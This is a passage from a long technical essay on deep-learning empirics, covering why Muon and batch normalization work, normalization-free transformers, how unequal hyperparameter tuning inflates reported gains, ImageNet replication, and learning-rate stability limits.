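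The theorem and the experiment don't contradict each other, because the proof concerns SignGD, and AdamW, which also uses running averages, evidently performs much better. The two versions of Muon also differed. The learning rate alone sets the length of a Muon step, however close the solution is, so Muon can only settle if the rate keeps shrinking. Ma and colleagues shrank it at every step, while Parviz and colleagues waited until progress had stopped, which may be why their Muon levelled off early, though they didn't test this. Either way, Muon's success with language models can't be explained simply by an advantage in factorizing badly conditioned matrices.

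Other explanations look at a single step. *Adam Improves Muon* (2026) describes Muon's update without momentum as steepest descent under the spectral norm. Among all changes whose largest singular value stays within a given limit, this update lowers the loss the most, to a first approximation. This description defines the update precisely but doesn't explain why that limit is the right one for a language model. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) compares the two optimizers' steps from the same weights. Based on the slope alone, both steps should lower the loss by similar amounts, but curvature, the bending of the loss, makes a long step lower it by less, and this shortfall can be smaller for Muon.

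Ma and colleagues summarise the work most directly related to the two-layer network. In that work, Muon improved results on data with many rare categories, apparently because it learns strong and weak patterns at more even rates. In such data, a component that accounts for a tiny share of the loss can still matter to somebody.

People are modifying Muon faster than anyone explains the changes. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) lists more than half a dozen variants, including MuonClip, which is meant to keep large training runs stable, and NorMuon, which also rescales each row of the update. According to *DGA-Muon* (October 2026), NorMuon consistently beats the original, but its way of computing the scaling is "largely heuristic".

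## Batch normalization: a method whose first explanation failed

Muon became popular before anyone could explain why it worked, whereas batch normalization came with an explanation that most researchers accepted. Ioffe and Szegedy, who both worked at Google, presented the method and the explanation in *Batch Normalization* (2015).

### The algorithm

At each training step, a unit computes one weighted sum for every example in the batch. Batch normalization treats each unit separately. Before the unit applies its nonlinear function, the program:

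1. computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the unit's sums across the batch;
2. subtracts μ from each sum and divides the result by σ;
3. multiplies by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β.

Written as a formula, with x for the original sum:

output = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

Suppose a batch has four images and one unit's sums are 3, 9, 11 and 17. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 5, so the normalized values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. Multiplying by γ = 2 and adding β = 1 gives −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8. Gradient descent adjusts γ and β along with the weights. Setting them to 5 and 10 would restore the original four numbers, so normalization doesn't restrict what the network can compute.

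An image's result now depends on the other images in its batch. If a different fourth image gives a sum of 37 instead of 17, the first image's normalized value changes from −1.4 to −0.92. Ioffe and Szegedy found that this random variation made the network less likely to overfit. After training, the program replaces the batch's mean and standard deviation with fixed values estimated from the training data, so an image's result no longer depends on the other images.

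They tested the method on a 13.6-million-parameter version of the ImageNet classifier Inception:

| Network | Learning rate | Steps to 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With batch normalization and other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same, with a higher learning rate | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

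The paper's abstract reports 14 times fewer training steps, but batch normalization alone accounts for a factor of 2.3. The rest came from raising the learning rate and making six other changes, such as shuffling the examples more thoroughly and distorting the images less. Batch normalization deserves credit for the higher learning rate, because the original network's parameters grew without limit at a rate of 0.0075. It's less clear whether it deserves credit for the gains from the other changes, since Ioffe and Szegedy didn't report trying them on the original network.

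### Internal covariate shift

Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation starts from the fact that gradient descent changes all the layers at once. Each layer adapts to inputs from the layers before it, but those layers also change at every step, so the distribution of its inputs keeps shifting and it has to readjust. Ioffe and Szegedy called this shift "internal covariate shift". It can also push a unit's sums into the nearly flat part of its nonlinear function, where learning almost stops. Batch normalization holds the mean and standard deviation steady, so in their view each layer would no longer have to keep readjusting and could learn faster.

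As evidence, they trained a small network on handwritten digits and plotted the inputs to one typical unit over 50,000 steps. The distribution of these inputs shifted during training without batch normalization and stayed much more stable with it. The normalized network also learned faster, but the experiment didn't show that the stability and the faster learning were causally linked.

Rahimi questioned this explanation in the 2017 talk. He asked what internal covariate shift is, what evidence there is that batch normalization reduces it, and why reducing it would speed up gradient descent.

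Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, used the same case as an example of speculation that readers take for explanation. Ioffe and Szegedy had defined internal covariate shift in words without saying how to measure it. Suppose one unit's average input moves by 1 while its spread stays the same, and another's average stays the same while its spread doubles. We can't tell from the definition which has shifted more, so their claim about it is hard to prove wrong. Lipton and Steinhardt also objected to the name. In statistics, "covariate shift" means that the inputs change while the correct answer for any given input stays the same, which is narrower than what Ioffe and Szegedy meant.

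Other researchers soon repeated the idea as fact. Lipton and Steinhardt quote a later paper's statement that it is "well-known" that this shift makes deep networks hard to train. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying "an important problem" and proposes a new method to remove it. By contrast, Lipton and Steinhardt praise the paper on dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training, for keeping its long speculation about a link with sexual reproduction in a section headed "Motivation", so that readers would not mistake it for a finding. Lipton and Steinhardt also give examples of disguised speculation from their own papers.

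### Adding the shift back

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation directly. They trained a standard convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, for 15,000 steps. Batch normalization made training much faster and raised test accuracy from 80% to 83%. But when they plotted the inputs of individual layers over time, the inputs in the normalized network were barely more stable than those in the plain one.

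They then trained a third network, in which they deliberately made the inputs unstable. After each normalization, the program multiplied a unit's values by a random factor between 1 and 1.25 and added a random shift between −0.5 and 0.5, with slight variations from image to image. It drew a new factor and shift for every unit at every step. If we ignore the slight variations, a factor of 1.2 and a shift of 0.4 turn the normalized values from the earlier example, −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, into −1.28, 0.16, 0.64 and 2.08. At the next step, a factor of 1.1 and a shift of −0.3 would turn the same four values into −1.84, −0.52, −0.08 and 1.24. The average of the next layer's inputs therefore jumps around throughout training.

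| Network | Stability of layer inputs | Training |
|---|---|---|
| No normalization | Slightly lower than with batch normalization | Slow |
| Batch normalization | Highest of the three | Fast |
| Batch normalization, then noise | Lowest of the three | Almost as fast |

The noise had almost no effect on the network with batch normalization. If batch normalization worked by keeping inputs stable, the noise should have destroyed most of its benefit. Santurkar and colleagues also added the same noise to the plain network, which then failed to train at all, so the noise was strong enough to matter.

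The noisy network counts against the old explanation, even though the next normalization layer removes part of the random shift before it spreads further. Ioffe and Szegedy had claimed that a layer learns faster when its inputs are stable. In the noisy network, the weights between two normalization layers had inputs that shifted more than those in the plain network, yet they learned much faster. The control experiment, however, shows that unstable inputs can ruin training in a network without normalization. Internal covariate shift may therefore be a real problem in some networks, although removing it is not what makes batch normalization useful.

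The mean and standard deviation may have been the wrong things to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues tried a definition closer to what gradient descent does. They computed one layer's gradient, updated all the earlier layers, and computed the gradient again. The more the updates change the layer's task, the more the two gradients differ. By this measure, batch normalization often increased the shift. The clearest case was a 25-layer linear network, similar to the two-layer network from the 2017 talk but deeper. The two gradients were nearly the same throughout training without normalization and almost unrelated with it, yet the normalized network did far better.

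This outcome supports both sides of the alchemy dispute. For three years, engineers had used batch normalization to train better networks while believing a wrong explanation, and their networks worked just as well after the explanation failed. This fits LeCun's claim that inventions usually come before the theories that explain them. But Rahimi had been right to doubt the explanation, and anyone could have shown it was wrong in 2015 with a standard network, small images and random numbers. Santurkar and colleagues cited Rahimi's talk and thanked him and Recht for comments on a draft.

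The wrong explanation probably also did some harm by leading researchers to pursue the wrong goal. Santurkar and colleagues tried three other ways of normalizing, which divide by a different measure of size, such as the largest value in the batch. All three trained about as well as batch normalization, even though the layers' inputs shifted more than in a network with no normalization. A researcher looking for methods that reduce internal covariate shift would have rejected all three.

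### A smoother loss

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization works by making the loss smoother. A loss is smooth if its slope changes little over a short distance. On a smooth loss, the gradient at the start of a step is still roughly right at the end, so the optimizer can take longer steps without overshooting.

To measure this, they stopped at many points during training, moved various distances along the gradient, and recorded the loss and the new gradient. In the plain network the loss varied widely, especially early on. The gradient also changed almost a hundred times as much as in the normalized network.

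They backed this up with a theorem about how steeply the loss depends on one unit's sums. For a batch of m examples, it states that

(slope with normalization)² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × [(slope without)² − A²/m − B²/m]

Here "slope" means the length of the vector of slopes, one for each example in the batch. A is the sum of those slopes in the network without normalization, and B is their sum after each is multiplied by its example's normalized value. If all of a unit's sums rise by the same amount, batch normalization subtracts the rise and the loss stays the same. The loss also stays the same if the sums all spread out in proportion. The normalized network therefore has no slope in those two directions, so the formula subtracts the unnormalized network's slope in each.

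The factor γ²/σ² can shrink or enlarge the bound. If γ is 1, it reduces the bound to a quarter when σ is 2 but quadruples it when σ is 0.5, in which case the theorem may guarantee no improvement. Santurkar and colleagues report that σ tends to be large in practice. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, more cautiously describes the smoothing as occurring in certain situations, for instance when γ is smaller than σ.

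The theorem also covers only a single training step. It compares a network that has one normalization layer with a network that has none, when both have the same weights, and it treats γ and β as constants. In real training, γ and β change, most layers have normalization, and the two networks have different weights after the first step. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the normalized network needs fewer steps overall.

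Santurkar and colleagues didn't test their new explanation as strictly as they tested the old one. Their noise test kept batch normalization but removed the stability. A matching test would keep batch normalization but remove the smoothness, to see whether training slows down, and the paper doesn't include one. The closest evidence is that the three alternative normalizations also smoothed the loss and sped up training, but this again shows only that the two occur together. The smoothness explanation is still much better supported than the one it replaced, because Santurkar and colleagues defined smoothness and measured it.

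They also left out residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, so that information can skip the block. They thought such networks already had some of the same benefits, which would have confused the comparison. Batch normalization may help residual networks by making most blocks contribute very little at the start of training, according to a theory that *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) summarises. A network with a hundred layers then behaves at first like a shallow one, which is easier to train. On this theory, the loss becomes smoother because the network is effectively shallower.

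### Length and direction

Another explanation was already in Ioffe and Szegedy's paper, a few pages after the one that failed. Doubling all of a unit's weights doubles its sums, along with their mean and standard deviation, so the normalized values don't change. Ioffe and Szegedy noted that multiplying the weights by some number also divides their gradient by that number, so larger weights get smaller gradients.

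This automatically limits the size of the steps relative to the weights. With weights ten times as large, the gradient is a tenth as large, so each step is a hundredth as large in proportion to the weights. Making the weights longer or shorter doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is at right angles to them, and a step of plain gradient descent can only make them longer. If their length is 10 and the step's length is 1, the new length is √101, or about 10.05. A learning rate that is too high therefore makes the weights grow until the steps are small enough in proportion. Unlike internal covariate shift, scale invariance follows from the formula by simple algebra, but we can't work out from the algebra how much of the measured speed-up scale invariance accounts for.

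*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) develops a related idea, that batch normalization separates the length of a unit's weights from their direction. A list of weights such as (3, 4) has a length of 5 and a direction of (0.6, 0.8). With batch normalization, only the direction affects the unit's normalized values, while γ sets their scale, so the optimizer can adjust direction and scale separately. Santurkar and colleagues describe the result as a proof that a variant of training with batch normalization is faster in some simple settings. Weight normalization, which separates length from direction without using the batch, seems to speed up training in a similar way. That speedup is hard to reconcile with any explanation that relies on stable inputs.

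These explanations are compatible. If the length of a network's weights doesn't affect its output, the loss has no slope in that direction, which may be part of why the loss is smooth. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several more explanations from the literature, including less sensitivity to the starting weights and steadier gradients through many layers. Ten years after the invention of batch normalization, researchers had many partial explanations but didn't agree on how much each one mattered.

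### Training without normalization

If normalization works by doing one thing, another method that does the same thing should be able to replace it. Zhu and colleagues credit Brock and colleagues with training high-performing convolutional residual networks without normalization in 2021. Brock's team used special starting weights, a rule that normalizes the weights and a limit on the size of gradients, along with heavy data augmentation and regularization. The need for so many measures suggests that batch normalization does several jobs at once.

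Most current language models use a different kind of normalization. Layer normalization applies the same formula, but it takes the mean and standard deviation over all the numbers that represent one token, so the rest of the batch doesn't matter. RMSNorm, a simpler version, doesn't subtract the mean. Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of removing layer normalization from a vision transformer (ViT-B) and measured its accuracy on ImageNet, after a simple search for a good learning rate:

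| Method | What it does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Normalizes each token | 82.3% |
| Fixup | Adjusts the starting weights | 77.2% |
| SkipInit | Adjusts the starting values | 74.1% |
| σReparam | Limits the largest singular value of the weights | 82.5% |
| Dynamic Tanh | Squashes each number separately | 82.8% |

Fixup and SkipInit both needed much lower learning rates to keep training from breaking down. Besides good initialization, this network evidently needs something to keep its values under control throughout training.

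### A squashing function in place of statistics

Zhu and four colleagues, including LeCun, developed Dynamic Tanh (DyT). They began by plotting the outputs of layer normalization against its inputs at each layer of trained transformers. The plot was close to a straight line in early layers and often an S-shaped curve in deeper ones. About 99% of the values fell in the straight middle part of the curve, and normalization squashed the few extreme ones.

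For any single token, subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation gives a straight line. The curve appears when many tokens are plotted together, because tokens with extreme values have larger standard deviations and therefore flatter lines, and the lines of different slopes combine to look like an S.

The function tanh has this shape, so they replaced each normalization layer with

DyT(x) = γ × tanh(αx) + β

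where α is one learned number per layer. With α at 0.5, γ at 1 and β at 0, an input of 0.2 becomes 0.10, an input of 2 becomes 0.76, and an input of 50 becomes 1.00. The program doesn't compute any mean or standard deviation.

With the original hyperparameters, ViT-B reached 82.5% accuracy with DyT and 82.3% with layer normalization. In LLaMA language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, DyT matched RMSNorm's average score on 15 tasks, and its training loss was never more than 0.01 higher. The largest of three image generators did somewhat worse with DyT.

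When Zhu and colleagues removed tanh and kept only α, training broke down, so the squashing is essential. When they removed α instead, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 81.1%. In trained networks, α followed 1 divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs. DyT therefore still does some normalizing, but it learns one scale for the whole layer, whereas layer normalization computes a new one for each token. *SCALAR* (2025) suggests from these results that squashing may be the main benefit of normalization in transformers. The experiments support this for extreme values, but the behaviour of α shows that scale also matters.

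DyT doesn't replace batch normalization nearly as well. In ResNet-50, a classic residual network, it cut accuracy from 76.2% to 68.9%. Zhu and colleagues guess that this is because such networks have a normalization layer after every layer of weights, but they didn't test this. Similar formulas are therefore not enough reason to apply an explanation of layer normalization to batch normalization.

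For language models, Zhu and colleagues also had to find the starting values of α by trying many combinations. The best value for most layers fell from 0.2 in the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.05 in the 70-billion one, and layers that feed attention needed larger values. The best values depended on the network's width and hardly at all on its depth, but the researchers could only guess why. So DyT gives some insight into normalization but adds a hyperparameter that nobody can derive.

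### Searching for a better curve

*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm using an approximation. It also proposes another S-shaped function, DyISRU, which handles extreme values more like normalization does. If a good replacement has to imitate normalization closely, DyISRU should outperform tanh.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, tested a function of the same form, x/√(x² + 1), among 16 candidates. It reached 82.3% accuracy on ViT-B, while tanh reached 82.6%. The error function erf, a rescaled version of the bell curve's running total, did best at 82.8%, and they named the resulting layer Derf. A straight line cut off at −1 and 1 reached 82.3%, the same as layer normalization. Closely imitating layer normalization doesn't seem to be what makes a function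 work well, though the differences are only a few tenths of a percentage point.

Before the search, they had changed one property of the functions at a time. Training failed if they moved the curve 2 units away from zero, let its output grow too fast, or made it flat for 3 units on either side of zero. Functions that rose and then fell again still trained, but reached only 80.7% to 81.6%. These are the kind of simple experiments Rahimi had asked for, and they give a designer usable rules without a theory behind them.

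Derf was the winner of a search, and such winners usually look a little better on the data used to choose them than they really are. But Derf also did slightly better than normalization on speech and DNA data, which were not used in the search. On a small GPT-2 language model, it only equalled layer normalization.

Chen and colleagues then measured the loss on the training data, and it was lower with normalization than with Derf on all ten networks. This fits the view that normalization makes it easier to lower the loss. Yet the networks with Derf did as well or better on new data. An explanation of why normalization speeds up training, such as Santurkar and colleagues', may therefore be correct without explaining which network does best on new data. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that Derf overfits less because it can't adapt to the statistics of its inputs.

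They are less careful about the oldest explanation. They write that the curve should be centred on zero because this could "reduce internal covariate shifts", although Santurkar and colleagues had published the noise test more than seven years earlier.

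## Reported improvements that careful tuning removed

Chen and colleagues checked Derf on kinds of data they hadn't used to find it. Researchers comparing a new method with an old one often skip this check. They may also spend weeks tuning the new method's hyperparameters but run the old one with settings copied from an earlier paper. This gives the new method more chances to do well, and readers can't always tell how many more.

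### Fifty tries against five

Suppose an old and a new training method are equally good. With either one, test accuracy across runs follows a bell curve with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. A team runs the old method 5 times and the new one 50 times, and publishes the best run of each. On average, the best of 5 runs reaches 81.2% and the best of 50 reaches 82.2%, so the team reports a one-point improvement that doesn't exist. Each of the 55 runs is equally likely to be the best, so the new method has a 91% chance (50/55) of looking better. It would usually look better even if it were half a point worse, because its best run would still average 81.7%.

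The team could avoid this error by publishing averages, or by rerunning the winning settings with new random numbers. Real tuning is harder to correct for. Each try uses different settings, and some settings really are better, so the gain from 50 tries may persist in every rerun. But the old method might have gained just as much from 50 tries, and the only way to find out is to tune it just as carefully.

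### An old language model beats its successors

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned three kinds of recurrent network, which read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The LSTM (long short-term memory) dated from 1997. The recurrent highway network and NAS, a design that a computer search had picked from thousands of candidates, dated from 2016. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate and five or six other hyperparameters for each, trying about 1,500 combinations for one of the LSTMs.

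The main test was the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The score was perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 60 corresponds to an even choice among 60 words.

| Network | Best earlier result (24–28 million parameters) | After equal tuning (24 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
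| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Equal tuning improved all three networks and moved the LSTM from last place to first. Even an LSTM with 10 million parameters scored 59.6, better than the best published NAS result of 62.4, which came from a network with 54 million. The LSTM also did best on a second collection, Wikitext-2, by a wider margin. On a third, where the networks predicted single characters, it practically tied with the highway network.

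Melis and colleagues retrained their best models from different random starting weights and found that perplexity varied by about 0.4. They regard a gap of 1.0 as reliable, so the LSTM's lead of 1.4 over NAS is real but small. Most settings close to the best one gave results within 3 points of it, so a slightly careless choice could have erased the LSTM's lead. They also couldn't rule out that their setup happened to give LSTMs an advantage. But the old design's improvement was not due to chance, because Merity and colleagues independently reached a perplexity of 57.3 that year with an LSTM of the same size.

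### Image generators and simulated robots

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which makes artificial images, and a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. Each learns from the other's successes. By 2017 researchers had proposed many variants, most of them with a different loss. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven. They tried 100 random combinations of hyperparameters for each variant on each of four sets of images, then retrained the best one 50 times from new starting weights. Their score was the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares statistics of the real and the artificial images. Lower is better again. These are the average scores for four of the variants:

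| Variant | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence that any variant consistently outperformed the original. That seems too strong given their own numbers. WGAN tied with the original on digits and had a better average on the other three datasets, and on faces the gap was several times the variation between runs. Their results do support the narrower claim that no variant won on every dataset, since WGAN GP was the best on faces but three times as bad as the original on digits.

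Their result about budgets is more convincing. When they allowed only a few tries per variant, they couldn't statistically distinguish the variants, and a weaker variant with many tries could beat a stronger one with few. A table of best scores is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the number of tries. They recommend reporting the full range of scores expected for a given budget.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, and results vary so much that even a fair comparison can go wrong. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah ten times with the same method, TRPO, and the same settings. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in a run. They then split the runs into two groups of five and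 averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages were so far apart that a standard statistical test put the odds of such a gap arising by chance at about 1 in 600, even though the groups differed only in their random seeds.

The test probably exaggerates the significance of the difference, because successive points on a learning curve aren't independent. Ten runs can also form two groups of five in 126 ways, so we can't tell from one striking split how common such splits are. Still, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson's team reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, as had the team's own paper.

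The choice of software mattered even more than the seed. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with networks of the same size, and the average rewards were 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher who compared a new method with the third implementation could have reported a large improvement without meaning to mislead anyone. On another simulated robot, replacing the small network in a method called PPO with a larger one cut the reward from 2,790 to 61, though the larger network may have needed different settings.

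### The winner's curse

Rahimi returned to the subject within months of his talk. With three colleagues at Google, D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek and Alex Wiltschko, he wrote a short paper called *Winner's Curse?* (2018). The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the value the most. In their view, machine learning rewarded wins on benchmarks so heavily that rigour had not kept up with the pace of publication. They proposed several remedies:

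- Tune the important hyperparameters of every method, including the old ones, and publish the results of the search.
- Run ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributed.
- Break performance down by subgroup, because a better overall score can hide a worse one for some part of the data.
- Run sanity checks on unusual data, such as objects against unfamiliar backgrounds.

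They also wanted each paper to include at least one case where the new method does no better than the old one.

These remedies catch different mistakes. A tuning report would show that one method got fifty tries and the other got five. A full ablation would have shown how much each of Ioffe and Szegedy's six other changes contributed to their faster training. The subgroup breakdown is the most relevant to Rahimi's worry about health care. Suppose a new diagnostic network raises overall accuracy from 90% to 91% but lowers it from 85% to 75% for patients over 80, who make up 5% of the data. The network would count as an improvement by overall accuracy, and only the breakdown would show that it does worse for older patients.

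None of this requires a theory of deep learning, so the paper is close to what Rahimi and Recht asked for in their addendum. The main obstacle to careful tuning is the amount of computation it takes. Repeating Lucic and colleagues' experiments would take almost seven years on a single graphics chip, even though the networks were small. Companies can't afford to train their largest models a hundred times to compare settings.

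### Optimizers that were twice as fast

The same problem recurred with optimizers for large language models. Several teams had claimed that their new optimizer trained such models twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) traces many of these claims to poorly tuned AdamW baselines. A number of the papers had run AdamW with a recipe from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that set the peak learning rate to 0.0006. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW nearly twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. In Wen and colleagues' tests on a model of similar size, the best peak learning rate was 0.008, more than ten times higher.

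They then compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimizer, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and continued until no further change did. They measured speed-up by comparing how many tokens of text each optimizer needed to reach the same loss. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens to reach a loss that another optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the other optimizer's speed-up is 1.3.

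No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon's speed-up was about 1.3 to 1.4 times on the smallest model and about 1.1 times on the largest, where it no longer improved the results on practical tests. When trained on the most text, the largest model averaged 67.0% on ten language tasks with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW. Wen and colleagues fitted a formula to these results and used it to predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion parameters.

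They also found that copying settings from one optimizer to another makes the comparison unfair. The best weight decay, which controls how much the weights shrink at each step, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer. Comparing optimizers before training ends is also misleading, because their loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

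Three months later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that Muon's advantage stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as they adjusted both the learning rate and the weight decay to the width of the model. When they adjusted neither, the advantage quickly disappeared.

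This suggests the study that exposed unequal tuning may have under-tuned Muon. For the larger models, Wen and colleagues readjusted only Muon's learning rate, because its other settings had seemed stable on the smaller ones. They ran a full search to check their predicted settings for the largest model, but only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues tried doubling and halving the learning rate and the weight decay for all four optimizers they compared, and none of these changes improved the results. The two teams also used different amounts of text and different batch sizes, so tuning may not explain the whole disagreement.

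Qiu and colleagues explain that such details matter so much because a language model's loss falls very slowly as computation grows, roughly in proportion to computation to the power of −0.05. A 2% difference in loss therefore corresponds to a difference of about 2/0.05 = 40% in computation. A slightly wrong weight decay that raises the loss by 1% can make an optimizer look 20% slower than it is.

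Wen has since reached a similar view of weight decay. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, propose Hyperball, which replaces weight decay by holding the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant. With it, Muon's advantage over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters rose from about 10% to between 20% and 30%. They also report a lower loss than AdamW's on an 8-billion-parameter model, but they chose the settings for both runs by hand, the practice the first paper had warned against.

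Even with perfect tuning, there may be no single fastest optimizer. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (October 2026) compares Muon and AdamW on small language and image models, starting each pair of runs from the same weights. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs when both optimizers used the same amount of data. Measured by training time, AdamW was ahead on language, partly because Muon's more complicated step takes longer to compute. When the experimenters picked a single setting at random, AdamW fell 7.5% short of the best result on average, compared with 13.7% for Muon. Muon might therefore suit someone with plenty of computing time and little data, while AdamW might suit someone who can try only one setting.

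So careful tuning reduced Muon's improvement to well under the claimed factor of two but did not remove it. How much remains in the largest models is unknown, because none of these comparisons tuned both optimizers on a model larger than 1.4 billion parameters.

### New photographs for old tests

Given these results, the whole history of benchmark competition might seem to be a case of the winner's curse. For almost a decade, researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images. The published winners were the best of a vast number of tries, so their scores might have reflected little more than a fit to those particular images.

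Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by collecting new images. They took photographs from the same sources and followed the original instructions for selecting and labelling them as closely as they could. This gave them 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, on which they ran classifiers from across the decade. Some of the results:

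| Classifier | Benchmark | Accuracy, old images | Accuracy, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| Best network tested | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% |

Every classifier did worse on the new images, but the ranking hardly changed. The progress was real as well. From AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, to PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old images and by 28.2 on the new ones. (Random features, the method that had won Rahimi and Recht their award, came 31st on both sets of CIFAR-10 images.)

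The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new test images, even though they had the most tuning behind them. If researchers had mostly been fitting their models to the old images, these models should have lost the most. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the old one minus 72.7 points, so a model with 90% on the old images gets 79.4% on the new ones, and a model with 95% gets 87.9%. A lead of 5 points therefore grows to 8.5. Recht and colleagues admit that reusing the test images could still have inflated all the scores by a similar amount, which their experiment couldn't detect.

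Recht and colleagues think the drop in accuracy came mainly from small differences in how people selected the images. For ImageNet, paid workers had marked the candidate photographs that showed, say, a bow tie. When Recht and colleagues used only the photographs that the most workers had marked, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the old test. When they matched the old test's mix of clear and doubtful pictures, average accuracy was 12 points lower. Both sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same website.

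These findings are consistent with those of Melis and Lucic if we distinguish how well a whole system performs from how much each part contributes. Competition on a shared benchmark compares finished systems, including their tuning. The recurrent highway network of 2016 predicted text better than the LSTMs published before it, but this was little evidence of whether the improvement came from the new design or the tuning. Melis and colleagues found that it came largely from the tuning. Organised trial and error is good at finding better systems when the differences between them are large compared with the noise, as they were on ImageNet. It is much worse at finding out why they are better, and with five noisy runs per method, as in reinforcement learning, it may not even identify the better system.

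The organisers of a competition can also fix some of its faults. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* describes AlgoPerf, a contest that compares training methods on the same hardware and several tasks, with explicit rules for how much each entrant may tune. According to Wen and colleagues, AlgoPerf's results also favoured optimizers that treat the weights as matrices, as Muon does.

Recht's view of benchmarks has shifted somewhat. In the 2017 addendum, he and Rahimi complained that "empirical" too often meant beating a benchmark. The 2019 paper calls exhaustive testing on the same images "an effective way to improve image classification models". That is weak evidence of Recht's personal view, since a footnote jokes that "Ben did none of the work". But a chapter on datasets in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2022), a textbook he wrote with Moritz Hardt, also treats shared benchmarks as a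 major source of the field's progress.

This supports much of LeCun's view of how better methods come about, but it doesn't show that a good test score is enough for high-stakes use. The 2019 paper names medicine among the areas that need both reliable models and reliable ways to measure them, and finds that neither is easy to achieve even with ordinary photographs. Someone who chose PNASNet for its 83% test score would have had one of the best classifiers available, but its accuracy would have been 72% on new pictures of the same things.

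## The learning rate: from rule of thumb to partial theory

A badly chosen learning rate made many of those comparisons unfair. Engineers have mostly found good rates by trying several values, discarding the runs in which the loss diverges, and keeping the best of the rest. Since 2021, researchers have explained a good part of what the learning rate does, so it is a fair test of whether theory can replace rules of thumb.

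### The classical limit

How large the learning rate can be depends on the curvature of the loss. Take a single direction with constant curvature c, and let x be the distance from the lowest point. The loss is then ½cx² and its slope is cx, so one step of gradient descent gives

new x = x − learning rate × cx = (1 − learning rate × c) × x

Every step multiplies the error x by the same factor. With a learning rate of 0.1, the outcome depends on the curvature:

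| Curvature | Factor per step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | The error shrinks slowly |
| 10 | 0 | One step reaches the lowest point |
| 15 | −0.5 | Each step overshoots, but the error halves |
| 20 | −1 | The error changes sign at every step and never shrinks |
| 25 | −1.5 | Each step lands farther away |

With a curvature of 25, an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.4, and after ten steps it is about 58. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore works only for curvatures below 20, and in general the curvature must be below 2 / learning rate. The one-parameter model used to introduce gradient descent has a curvature of 8, which is why its loss rose whenever the learning rate was above 2/8 = 0.25.

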